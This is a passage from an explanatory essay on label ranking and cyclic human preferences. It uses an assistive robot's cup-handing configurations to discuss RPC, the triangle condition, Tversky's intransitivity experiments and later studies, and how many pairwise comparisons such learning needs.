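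In the cup example, if we use the classifiers' probabilities directly, the threshold has to be just above 0.6. This removes C over A and keeps A over B and B over C. Step 4 then adds A over C, so the method returns the full ranking A, B, C. It can't leave A and C undecided while keeping the other two preferences, because a partial order has to be transitive. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would be more cautious, but it would keep only A over B and lose the fairly strong preference for B over C. If all three preferences had a probability of 0.6, the method would leave every pair undecided, which is more informative than an arbitrary ranking.

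The table compares the three approaches on the matrices discussed so far. The last row is the 60–40 example, which has no cycle.

| P(A over B), P(B over C), P(C over A) | Voting | Kemeny | Abstention, lowest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.55 | A, C, B | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | all six rankings tie | A, B, C and B, C, A and C, A, B tie | nothing decided |
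| 0.6, 1, 0.4 | B, A, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |

Cheng and colleagues tested abstention on eight label-ranking datasets, using ten RPC rankers each time. Accuracy on the pairs the program decided improved on all eight, but usually slightly. On the vowel data, Kendall's tau rose from 0.647 to 0.657, and the largest gain was from 0.910 to 0.941. The program still decided about 99 percent or more of the pairs. As in the 2008 tests, the data contained no cyclic preferences.

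This version of the method would also miss a real cycle. Each of the ten rankers runs both stages of RPC, which removes any cycle before the program compares the rankers. If all ten predicted 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 for our user, all ten would return A, B, C, and the program would treat this as perfect agreement. Abstention in this form detects only disagreement between rankers. To detect conflict within one person's preferences, the program would have to apply the threshold to the pairwise probabilities.

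Cheng and Hüllermeier (2011), in *Label Ranking with Abstention*, ruled out cycles from the start. Their method predicts a probability distribution over rankings, using either the Plackett-Luce model or the Mallows model, in which rankings become less likely the further they are from a central one. They prove that if pairwise probabilities come from one of these models, keeping only the preferences with probabilities above a threshold of 1/2 or higher always gives a partial order. The method could abstain over a wider range than the 2010 method and was often more accurate. But this guarantee depends on assuming transitivity, since neither model can represent a cycle.

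### Reporting calibrated probabilities

A program could also skip the ranking and report the matrix, provided that the probabilities are reliable. In the tests by Thies and colleagues, RPC's probabilities were mostly well calibrated until the researchers converted them to Plackett-Luce scores. (In older work, "calibrated label ranking" meant something else, namely adding a point to the ranking that separates relevant labels from irrelevant ones.)

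The conversion finds the Bradley-Terry strengths that best reproduce the probabilities. These strengths depend only on each label's total votes, so the conversion removes cycles just as voting does. In the cup example, the fitted probabilities around the cycle are about 0.63, 0.53 and 0.33 instead of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The last is the probability that the user prefers C to A, so the conversion reverses that prediction.

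However, even perfectly calibrated pairwise probabilities do not determine the probabilities of full rankings. Thies and colleagues give an example in which all six rankings of three labels are equally likely, but a model assigns 1/3 to one ranking, 1/3 to its reverse and 1/12 to each of the others. Every pairwise probability is 1/2 under both the true distribution and the model's, so the model's pairwise probabilities are calibrated even though its ranking probabilities are wrong.

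The same problem affects cycles, because a cycle in the predictions doesn't show whether any individual has cyclic preferences. Suppose the classifiers correctly predict a probability of 0.6 for A over B, B over C and C over A for everyone in a group. Perhaps 60 percent of the group have this cycle and 40 percent have the opposite one. Alternatively, nobody may have a cycle, with 80 percent split evenly between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and 20 percent split evenly between the other three. Both groups produce the same matrix, so telling them apart requires asking the same person about all three pairs.

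## Does label ranking really avoid assuming transitivity?

Label ranking avoids assuming transitivity in training but not in its output. RPC accepts training data in which someone's preferences form a cycle, and the preference matrix its classifiers produce can also contain a cycle, but the ranking it returns can't. The justification for the method also relies on transitivity, because its developers assume that everyone has a true ranking and treat a cycle in the data as an error.

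### The assumption of a true ranking

In 2003, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier assumed that "for each instance, there exists a total order of the labels", meaning a ranking without ties. They thought this acceptable for many applications, "at least for the true preferences". But the preferences people reveal are often incomplete or inconsistent, so RPC doesn't require recorded preferences to be transitive.

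They explain inconsistent data by saying that people have a true order but sometimes report it incorrectly. They simulated this with the artificial agents from their other tests, keeping some of the pairwise preferences in each agent's true ranking and replacing the rest with coin flips. When they replaced 80 percent, each recorded preference was correct with probability 0.6. The recorded preferences among any three labels would then form a cycle 24 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6). Even so, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings stayed above 0.8.

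So RPC can learn from data full of cycles, but in this experiment success meant recovering the underlying rankings despite them. The errors were random and largely cancelled out over a thousand training examples. If a few people really had cyclic preferences and most people with the same features did not, the majority would outweigh them in much the same way.

In 2008, Hüllermeier and colleagues kept the assumption that there is a true ranking. Their voting theorem allows people with the same features to have different rankings, but each ranking is transitive. In later work, Cheng and Hüllermeier still define label ranking as a task in which each instance has a complete and transitive order of the labels.

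### The triangle condition

If everyone has a ranking, the correct pairwise probabilities must satisfy a rule that Hüllermeier and colleagues describe as a weak form of transitivity. For any three labels,

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1.

This is the triangle condition. A short proof considers all the people with the same features:

1. A share 1 − P(A over B) of them prefer B to A, and a share 1 − P(B over C) prefer C to B.
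2. Even if these two groups don't overlap, everyone else prefers A to B and B to C. Everyone else makes up at least P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1 of the total.
3. Each of these remaining people has a ranking, so they also prefer A to C. P(A over C) is therefore at least as large as their share.

The proof uses transitivity only in step 3. In the cup example, A is the robot putting the cup on the table, B is putting it on the wheelchair's tray and C is holding it out. If 90 percent of people prefer the table to the tray and 80 percent prefer the tray to having the robot hold the cup out, at most 30 percent lack at least one of these preferences. At least 70 percent therefore have both and, by transitivity, must prefer the table to having the robot hold the cup out, but the classifiers predicted only 40 percent.

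Hess, Daly and Batley (2018), in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, give an equivalent form that is easier to check:

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers. Six of them are rankings, and each ranking agrees with either one or two of the three preferences in the sum. The other two are cycles, one agreeing with all three preferences and the other with none. The average number of agreements in any group of people with rankings is therefore between 1 and 2.

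The sum for the cup example is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3, so no mixture of rankings could produce these probabilities. If the probabilities are correct, at least 30 percent of people must give answers that form the cycle, because a cycle adds 3 to the sum and a ranking adds at most 2. If all three probabilities are 0.6, the sum is 1.8 and the condition holds, even though the majority preferences form a cycle.

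Hüllermeier and colleagues also prove that the converse holds for three labels. If the probabilities satisfy the condition, some mixture of rankings produces them. When all three probabilities are 0.6, one such mixture is the group described earlier in which nobody has cyclic preferences. For the cup example, their formula gives the ranking ACB a share of minus 30 percent, which is impossible.

The triangle condition differs from weak stochastic transitivity, which rules out majority cycles. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) points out that probabilities can satisfy either condition without the other. The table shows all four combinations.

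| P(A over B), P(B over C), P(C over A) | Sum | Do majority preferences form a cycle? | Could a mixture of rankings produce them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 2.3 | yes | no |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | yes | yes |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 2.2 | no | no |
| 0.65, 0.55, 0.35 | 1.55 | no | yes |

The third row could describe one person who answers the same questions many times. Perhaps she ranks the options A, B, C but finds A and C hard to compare, so she answers that question almost at random. Her probabilities violate the triangle condition even though her preferences are transitive. A violation shows that the answers don't all come from rankings, but it doesn't prove that anyone has cyclic preferences.

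The second row has a consequence for utility functions. In a random utility model, each option's utility can vary from person to person or from moment to moment, and people always choose the option with the highest utility at the time. Hess and colleagues report that, with up to five options, pairwise choices fit such a model exactly when they satisfy the triangle condition. So even if A is chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.6, everyone could still have a utility function. These probabilities rule out only models such as Bradley-Terry, in which one fixed set of utilities determines all the probabilities.

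*Matrix Rationalization via Partial Orders* (Totschnig, Vasishta and Vetta, 2024) explains that with six or more options, the condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient. It describes finding a concise test for the general case as an open problem dating back to the 1950s. The robot's 27 configurations contain 2,925 sets of three, and a matrix could satisfy the condition on all of them and still not match any mixture of rankings.

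### Why separate training is "not fully legitimate"

If everyone has a ranking, the correct probabilities satisfy the triangle condition, but RPC trains its classifiers separately, and nothing makes their predictions satisfy it. Hüllermeier and colleagues call independent training "not fully legitimate" because of this. They say violations were not very likely in their experience, and they mention enforcing the condition as a possible improvement.

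They give no figures for how often violations occurred. Their data also came from complete rankings, so a low rate of violations is reassuring about the classifiers but is not evidence about people with cyclic preferences.

The difficulty is more serious when the classifiers are more confident. If they output only zeros and ones, as in the toy example, every cycle violates the condition, because the sum is 3 or 0. If they output probabilities, a cycle can satisfy the condition only when its three probabilities average no more than 2/3. Under the assumptions of RPC, a cycle within this limit can come from people with different rankings, but a stronger one means that at least one classifier is wrong.

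This is awkward for the claim that label ranking captures cyclic preferences. The clearest example is a user who always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Her pairwise probabilities are all 1, which the theory behind RPC rules out. The classifiers could still learn them, since their training doesn't check the triangle condition. But the proof that voting gives the best ranking wouldn't apply to her, and there would be no true ranking to compare the prediction with.

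Hüllermeier and colleagues suggest a way to repair matrices that violate the condition. The program raises any entry below the condition's minimum to that minimum, and repeats this until no entry is too small. In the cup example, P(A over C) rises from 0.4 to 0.7, P(B over A) from 0.1 to 0.4 and P(C over B) from 0.2 to 0.5. The two entries for each pair now add up to 1.3, so the program would have to rescale them to use them as probabilities. P(C over A) would then fall from 0.6 to 0.46, which would remove the cycle even if the preferences really were cyclic.

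### The fast and silent robot

Shankar and colleagues illustrate cyclic preferences with the user whom a fast, silent robot startles, although this user otherwise prefers fast to slow and silent to talkative. These utilities fit that description:

| | Talkative | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 | 0 |
| Slow | 1 | 2 |

The user prefers a fast robot to a slow one when it talks (utility 3 against 1) and a silent robot to a talkative one when it is slow (2 against 1). Since every configuration has a utility, these preferences do not form a cycle.

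The attributes in the example interact, since which speed is better depends on whether the robot talks. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, develop a way of representing such preferences. They call an attribute preferentially independent of the others if a person's preferences among its values stay the same whatever values the other attributes have. In one of their examples, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with the fish soup but red with the vegetable soup. The preferred wine depends on the soup, yet the four possible dinners have a clear order, from fish soup with white wine down to vegetable soup with white wine.

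In the robot example, the user's preferred speed depends on whether the robot talks, and whether the user wants it to talk depends on its speed. This mutual dependence between two attributes differs from a cycle of preferences, which involves three or more options.

What the example does rule out is an additive utility function, which gives each attribute its own number and adds them up. If being fast raises the utility of a talkative robot, it must raise the utility of a silent one by the same amount. Likewise, if silence makes a slow robot better, it must make a fast one better. An additive function would therefore put the fast and silent robot first instead of last. One extra term solves the problem:

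u = 1 + 2 × fast + 1 × silent − 4 × fast × silent,

where "fast" and "silent" are each 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. This formula gives the four utilities in the table.

The example can be read as a cycle if we suppose that the user prefers fast to slow even when the robot is silent. They would then prefer fast and silent to slow and silent, and slow and silent to slow and talkative. If they dislike the fast, silent robot enough to prefer the slow, talkative one to it, these three preferences form a cycle. But the first preference is hard to reconcile with the reason Shankar and colleagues give, because a user who is startled by a fast, silent robot has a good reason to prefer a slow, silent one. We could test whether the user has that first preference by asking them to compare those two configurations.

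The complaint does apply to a common way of learning preferences for robots. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, write that existing algorithms learned reward functions (utility functions for a robot's behaviour) that were linear in features usually chosen by hand by a programmer. A linear function of speed and talking is additive, so it can't represent the startled user's preferences. In a driving task, Katz and colleagues improved the predictions by adding a feature that a neural network learned from people's comparisons.

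In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) replaced the linear reward function with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of an unknown function, fitted to pairwise comparisons. In their mini-golf task, a robot hit a ball towards one of eight targets, and users could value each target differently. A linear reward function would need several features for this, such as the distance to every target, while a nonlinear one needs only the speed and angle of the shot. The Gaussian process can represent complicated interactions, but it still gives each behaviour a single number, so the preferences it represents are transitive.

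### What comparing whole configurations adds

RPC can handle the startled user without an interaction term if each label is a whole configuration. "Fast and silent" is then its own label, and the classifiers can learn that the user prefers each of the other three. A table with one utility per configuration would work equally well and be smaller, since four configurations need only four utilities, while RPC predicts six pairwise preferences.

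The extra predictions matter only for preferences that no utility function can represent. If a person is never indifferent, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of preferences over the six pairs. Of these, 24 are rankings, which utilities can represent. The other 40 contain at least one cycle, and only the pairwise matrix can represent them. The startled user's preferences, given the utilities above, are one of the 24 rankings.

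Label ranking could also represent this user by treating the two speeds as labels and whether the robot talks as a feature of the situation. Hüllermeier and colleagues note that each preference statement in the approach of Boutilier and colleagues corresponds to a label ranking. Here, the program would predict fast over slow when the robot talks, and slow over fast when it is silent. Shankar and colleagues describe human preferences as "frequently intransitive and context-dependent", but these are separate properties. A cycle is impossible with only two labels, so this version captures the effect of context without intransitivity. A method that learns a score for each speed, depending on whether the robot talks, could do the same.

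Comparing pairs of labels has advantages over scoring them even when preferences are transitive. For example, Hüllermeier and colleagues expect the pairwise approach to be better suited to people who are indifferent between some labels or can't compare them, because a utility function always puts the labels in one order. They don't list handling cyclic preferences among its benefits.

The greater flexibility is a disadvantage when data are scarce. When Hüllermeier and colleagues removed labels at random from the training rankings, RPC lost somewhat more accuracy than the methods based on scores. They attribute this to the larger number of models RPC has to train.

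The claim by Shankar and colleagues holds for the preference matrix. Because RPC learns each pair separately, the matrix can represent a cycle that no fixed utility function can. The cycle is only a guess unless the program has data on every pair in it from similar people or situations. The program also has to use the matrix itself, not the ranking that voting produces from it. If a single user has already compared every pair, a list of their answers preserves the cycle just as well, without any machine learning.

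## Do people's preferences form cycles?

Some people's preferences probably form cycles, but the clearest evidence comes from choices that researchers designed to produce cycles. Most people in these studies choose in ways that fit transitive preferences. Estimates of how many people have cyclic preferences depend on how researchers separate a real cycle from a slip or a change of mind.

### Small differences that add up

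Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, began with a rule that could lead a careful person to form a cycle of preferences. The person decides between two options by the more important attribute if they differ enough on it, and otherwise by the other attribute.

Suppose a user cares most about how quickly a robot brings a cup, but ignores differences of less than five seconds and then picks the quieter robot. There are three configurations:

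- A takes 30 seconds and is the quietest.
- B takes 27 seconds and is louder.
- C takes 24 seconds and is the loudest.

The user prefers A to B and B to C, ignoring the three-second difference in each pair. But A and C differ by six seconds, which is enough to matter, so the user prefers C to A, which completes a cycle.

Tversky tested this idea with five gambles. Each card gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. In a first session, 18 Harvard undergraduates chose between pairs of gambles. For the main experiment, Tversky invited the eight who usually took the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours on the list, but took the better chance when choosing between the first and the last. They chose 20 times between the gambles in each pair over five weekly sessions, with other gambles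 mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers.

The table shows how often one of the eight chose the gamble in each row over the gamble in each column.

| Gamble | Chance | Prize | over b | over c | over d | over e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | – | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | – | – | 0.80 | 0.60 |
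| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | – | – | – | 0.85 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | – | – | – | – |

This person usually chose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but chose e over a 85 percent of the time. If a label ranker predicted these probabilities, voting would give the five gambles almost equal scores, between 1.85 and 2.15. Six of the eight people had cycles in their majority choices, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky found the violations statistically significant for five of these six people.

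The spacing of the options matters. Tversky gave 36 other students the short screening test with three sets of gambles. With the original set, 13 of them showed the pattern he was looking for. With larger steps in the chance of winning, only 6 did, and with smaller steps in the prize, 8 did. He also lists several earlier studies of preferences that found no significant violations of transitivity, and suggests that researchers are unlikely to find cycles without a theory of where to look.

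In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants. The more intelligent applicants had lower scores for emotional stability and social skills. Fifteen of 36 students passed a similar screening, and Tversky made new sets of applicants for them based on the difference in intelligence that each student seemed to ignore. About 31 percent of the triples in their answers formed a cycle, compared with the 20 percent expected if their choices were noisy but transitive and the 30 percent expected if they followed his rule. None of the students had noticed the cycles. When one student saw the record, he or she said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but then agreed that the rule was a reasonable way to choose.

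Ignoring small differences is an extreme case of a more general process, in which someone compares two options attribute by attribute, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results. If a difference twice as large always matters twice as much, this gives the same choices as a utility function. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, any departure from this proportionality produces a cycle among some of the possible options. The robot's configurations have three attributes (speed, talking and distance), but each has only three levels, so the 27 configurations might not include a cycle.

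### Counting circles in one person's answers

The usual way to measure inconsistency in pairwise answers goes back to the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith in 1940. They counted circular triads, meaning sets of three options for which the person's three answers form a circle. There is no need to inspect every triple. In a triple without a circle, exactly one option beats both of the others. An option with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triples, so for n options

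circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

In the majority choices of Tversky's participant, every gamble beats two others, so there are 10 − 5 × 1 = 5 circular triads, the most that five options allow.

A count from a single pass through the pairs can't show whether the person has cyclic preferences. Suppose someone has a perfect ranking but gives the wrong answer to each question with probability e. Three answers form a circle if the person slips only on the best against the worst option, or on both of the other questions but not on that one. The probability is

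e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

If someone whose preferences contain no cycles answers one in ten comparisons wrongly, 9 percent of triples will still form cycles on average. For the robot's 27 configurations, that is about 263 cycles.

The number of three-option cycles also depends on which pairs of options a person slips on. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example with 102 options in which all answers but one fit a perfect ranking. If that answer reverses two options that are two places apart in the ranking, it creates one cycle. If it reverses the first and last options, it creates 100.

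Very high counts are hard to interpret too. A person who answers at random produces circles in a quarter of all triples on average. With 27 configurations, that is about 731 circles, and the largest possible number is 819. Tversky therefore recommended asking repeatedly about a few well-chosen options instead of asking about many options only a few times.

Repeating the questions helps distinguish real cycles from slips, because people rarely make the same slips twice. If the person with a perfect ranking answers the same three questions twice, still slipping one time in ten, there is about a 0.7 percent chance that the same cycle appears both times. For a person with a real cycle and the same rate of slips, the chance is 53 percent.

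### Why the choice of test changes the verdict

Repeating the same choices can distinguish cyclic preferences from occasional mistakes, but not necessarily from preferences that change over time. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with a student who, three times a week, offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places, A, B and C. She always picks the one closer to where she is teaching that day. Her three classrooms give the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, so over time she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, even though her preferences on any given day are transitive.

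Weak stochastic transitivity fits the idea that a person has one fixed order and sometimes departs from it by mistake. The adviser violates this condition. She satisfies the triangle condition, which allows the order to change from one choice to the next, because her three probabilities add up to exactly 2. Other people violate the triangle condition without having a cycle in their majority choices, so neither condition is strictly more lenient than the other.

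The adviser's preferences appear cyclic because the label ranker is missing a feature. If her classroom were an input, the ranker could predict a different ranking for each day. Someone using a robot might also appear to have cyclic preferences if those preferences change with pain or tiredness that the ranker doesn't have as inputs.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle condition to Tversky's eight participants, six violated it, but only one violation was statistically significant. They also ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated versions of Tversky's gambles, a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as coffees and films. Each student chose 20 times between the gambles in each pair. One student significantly violated the condition in both cash sets, and nobody did in the prize set. Of 107 datasets that pooled many people's answers,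 four had significant violations, about the number expected by chance.

Researchers have also disagreed about how to analyse the data from Tversky's eight participants. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's significance test in 1985. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober later used Bayesian methods, which compare how well different models predict the data. Ranyard and colleagues repeated the analysis of weak stochastic transitivity with a more accurate test.

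| Analysis | Condition | People with clear violations |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky, 1969 | weak stochastic transitivity | 5 |
| Iverson and Falmagne, 1985 | weak stochastic transitivity | 1 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues, 2011 | triangle condition | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014 (Bayesian) | weak stochastic transitivity | 6 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014 (Bayesian) | triangle condition | 3 |
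| Ranyard and colleagues, 2024 | weak stochastic transitivity | 3 |

Satisfying the triangle condition doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive. If a person always has the same cyclic preferences but makes mistakes in a third of the answers, the three probabilities are 2/3 each and the condition holds. The participant in the table of gambles violates the condition for six of the ten triples, but never by more than 0.15, and the violations aren't significant in Regenwetter and colleagues' test (p = 0.34). They acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also explain the data, but prefer the transitive explanation because it is simpler.

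### Later evidence

Ranyard and colleagues compared transitive models with models that allow cycles, using Tversky's data and four later studies with the same kind of gambles. In their main model, a person's preference for the larger prize changes by a fixed amount with each step between two gambles on the list. For the participant in the table, the model predicts that the probability of choosing the larger prize is 0.82 when the gambles are neighbours, then 0.64, 0.40 and 0.20 as they get further apart. The averages in the data are 0.81, 0.65, 0.43 and 0.15.

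Three of the five studies tested everyone without screening, 77 people in all. A model with cycles had the strongest support for 31 of them, or 40 percent. For 12 of the 31, the fitted model satisfies the triangle condition, so changing rankings could also explain their choices. That leaves 19 people, about a quarter of those tested. The models with cycles did better partly because they make specific predictions, which this kind of comparison rewards, while the transitivity conditions allow a wide range of behaviour.

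People who showed cycles once tended to show them again, which random slips would not explain. Ranyard and colleagues used one set of each person's choices to predict whether a model with cycles would fit another set. The model fit the second set for about two-thirds of the 29 people they expected it to fit, and for about 15 percent of the 31 others.

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to test whether cycles are real or caused by slips. People usually take longer to choose when their preference is weak, which is also when they are most likely to slip. If slips caused most cycles, most cycles should include at least one slow choice. In two existing datasets, however, 54 percent and 90 percent of the cycles contained only fast choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also developed a stricter method based on the full distribution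 of response times, and concluded that a substantial share of the cycles were real. This evidence doesn't depend on a particular model of slips, but it assumes that response times are a good guide to the strength of preferences.

They found that in the most common cycles, people accepted a series of small trade-offs but reversed their preference when they saw the total change. This is close to Tversky's explanation, although in their example people accept slightly smaller prizes for slightly better chances, the opposite of what his participants did. *Violations of choice transitivity depend on “within-attribute” vs. “within-alternative” processes* (2023) also reports cycles in three experiments, using the strict analysis that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend.

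Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) looked for cycles and found few. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, they first measured each person's preferences, then built choices that should produce a cycle for that person according to two theories.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed sets of three gambles such as these, each with three equally likely outcomes:

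| Gamble | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | £15 | £15 | £3 |
| Y | £10 | £10 | £10 |
| Z | £27 | £5 | £5 |

Gamble X pays more than gamble Y in two of the three outcomes, Y pays more than gamble Z in two, and Z pays more than X in two. Someone who always picks the gamble that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, which is a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna reported that cycles could be the most common pattern of choices, even after they considered transitive explanations.

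In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum (2023) reports smaller effects after separating preferences from errors. He asks each person the same question more than once in a session and assumes that their preference doesn't change in between. If 20 percent of answers change, and errors are equally likely in both directions, then the error rate e satisfies 2e(1 − e) = 0.2, so e is about 11 percent. When he reanalysed Butler and Pogrebna's data, 4 of their 11 sets of gambles showed small but significant violations of transitivity. He then gave those four sets to 22 people, 60 times each. One person's violations fitted the rule of picking the gamble more likely to win, and six others showed some cyclic behaviour. In the 2023 study, 220 people answered each question four times, and about 3 percent of the preference patterns were cyclic after correction for error.

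Birnbaum's correction depends on preferences staying the same during a session. His earlier comment, *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), contrasts this approach with that of Regenwetter and colleagues, whose model has the person draw a preference order at random for every choice. The difference affects how to question someone. If the adviser answered all three questions on the same day, her answers would never form a cycle, but if each question came on a random day, they would form one a third of the time.

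The estimates of 25 percent and 3 percent come from different gambles and methods, so they don't contradict each other. We can't infer from either how many robot users have cyclic preferences. Tversky's results suggest that cycles are most likely when the configurations form a chain of small trade-offs, for example when the robot gets slightly faster and slightly louder at each step.

### Are cyclic preferences irrational?

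The standard argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose a user would rather the robot put a cup on the tray than hold it out, put it on the table than on the tray, and hold it out than put it on the table. The robot is holding the cup out. The user would pay a cent to switch to the tray, another to switch to the table, and a third to have the robot hold the cup out again. They have then paid three cents to end up where they started, and could do it again.

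Even if nobody charges for switching, a cycle among three options makes the result depend on the order of the questions. If a program asks the user to compare two of the options and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins, so the program would identify whichever option it left until last as the user's favourite.

Tversky accepted that transitivity is a compelling principle, but he doubted that people who violate it are necessarily irrational. Comparing complicated options attribute by attribute saves effort and usually gives a good answer. It fails when someone arranges the options to exploit it, as Tversky did in his experiments and as happens in a money pump. The money pump also works only on someone who considers each trade separately, because a person who notices that they are paying to get back to where they started can refuse the next trade.

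Another reply is that an option's value can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose two people each choose one of Butler and Pogrebna's gambles, and whoever gets more money wins. Then X is the right choice against Y, Y against Z, and Z against X. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) argues more generally that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases.

Most of Tversky's participants thought people's preferences are and should be transitive. He also cites a 1965 study by MacCrimmon in which people who saw their own intransitive choices tended to change them. So if a robot finds a cycle in a user's answers, the user may want to change some of them.

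### Judgments about robots

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) measured how consistently people judge robot behaviour. Forty-two people watched pairs of videos in which a simulated robot arm picked up a can and put it in a bin, and said which video they preferred. Each person judged 105 different pairs, 10 of them twice. People gave the same answer on 79 percent of the repeated pairs with an ordinary interface, and on 89 percent with FARPLS, a system that highlights important moments and unusual features in the videos.

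These figures measure whether people repeat their answers, not whether their preferences are cyclic, but they show how many circles to expect from slips alone. If everyone has a fixed ranking and each answer has an independent probability e of being a slip, the share of repeated answers that change is 2e(1 − e), and the share of triples that form circles is half that, e(1 − e). With the ordinary interface, 21 percent of answers changed, so about 10.5 percent of triples would form circles. At that rate, a user who compared every pair of the 27 robot configurations once would produce about 307 circles without having any cyclic preferences. Under FARPLS, 11 percent of answers changed, which would give about 161 circles. These estimates are rough because slips are more likely when two options are similar, and because the system's scoring allowed a middle value between the two videos.

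Some of the changes may reflect new criteria rather than slips. In interviews with 12 other people before the main study, Lyu and colleagues found that some changed their criteria as they saw more videos. One participant thought at first that the robot must never knock a can over, because it might not be able to pick it up again. He gave this less weight after seeing the robot push a can over and then grab it. Early answers based on one set of criteria and later answers based on another can form a cycle, even if the person had a clear ranking at each stage. Other participants missed details, such as a small collision between the can and the table.

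Researchers could also look for cycles directly in data like these. The 105 pairs came from 30 videos, and if they were chosen at random, each person would have judged all three pairs in about 56 triples of videos. To find out whether any cycles were real, researchers would have to ask the same person about those triples again, preferably after they had seen enough of the robot to settle on what they cared about.

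## How many comparisons does it need, and can fewer do?

The number of comparisons depends on whose preferences the program is learning. Ranking by pairwise comparison (RPC) needs data from many people to predict what new users will like, but each person needs to answer only a few questions. A program that records all of one person's preferences has to ask about every pair if those preferences may contain cycles, which means 351 questions for the robot's 27 configurations.

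### Spreading the questions over many people

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier think the main limitation of RPC is probably that it needs enough training examples for every pair of labels. They expect it to be of little use when there are very many labels and each person has expressed few preferences, as when a shop recommends products from a large catalogue. With 27 configurations, the requirement is manageable. If each of the 351 classifiers needs 50 answers, the total is 17,550, which could come from 50 people who compare every pair or from 500 people who answer about 35 questions each.

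An experiment by Hüllermeier and colleagues suggests that these two plans would work about equally well. They deleted each label from each training ranking with some probability and kept the preferences among the remaining labels. A preference survives only if both of its labels do, so deleting 30 percent of the labels removes about half of the preferences. All three methods handled the missing data well, although RPC lost somewhat more accuracy than the two based on scores. The results were almost identical when the researchers removed whole training examples instead, so accuracy depended on the total number of preferences rather than on how many came from each example.

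This saving depends on people with similar features having similar preferences. It doesn't depend on transitivity, because RPC never fills in a missing answer. But how researchers divide the questions affects whether they can detect cycles in an individual's preferences. If each of the 500 people answers 35 of the 351 questions at random, each person will, on average, compare all three pairs in fewer than 3 of the 2,925 possible triples. If each person instead gets nine random configurations and compares all 36 pairs, every person completes 84 triples. Each pair still gets about 50 answers, and about 14 people complete each triple.

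Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier also tested which preferences matter most, using the simulated agents from their 2003 study. They trained RPC on 1,000 agents in three ways: with all pairs of actions, with only the pairs that include the agent's favourite action, and with only the other pairs.

| Actions | Training preferences | Number per agent | Wrong favourite predicted | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
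| 5 | all pairs | 10 | 13.4% | 0.907 |
| 5 | pairs with the favourite | 4 | 14.4% | 0.783 |
| 5 | the other pairs | 6 | 32.7% | 0.872 |
| 10 | all pairs | 45 | 15.8% | 0.940 |
| 10 | pairs with the favourite | 9 | 16.7% | 0.711 |
| 10 | the other pairs | 36 | 24.3% | 0.937 |
| 20 | all pairs | 190 | 24.0% | 0.966 |
| 20 | pairs with the favourite | 19 | 26.4% | 0.697 |
| 20 | the other pairs | 171 | 32.3% | 0.966 |

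With 20 actions, the 19 preferences that involve the favourite predict a new agent's favourite almost as well as all 190, but they predict the rest of the ranking much less well. That could be enough for a robot that will only use one configuration. A person can also supply all 19 at once by naming a favourite. This shortcut assumes the favourite would win every direct comparison, which is a weaker assumption than full transitivity but can still fail. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and names A the favourite, the program will wrongly record a preference for A over C.

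Deleting preferences at random was less efficient. RPC still performed reasonably well with about half of them, but its predictions were much worse when random deletion left only as many preferences as involve the favourite. Replacing a preference with a coin flip did more harm than leaving it out. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier explain that one more correct example hardly changes a classifier that already works well, while a wrong one can change it a lot. So it is better to stop asking users for preferences if they get tired and start to answer at random.

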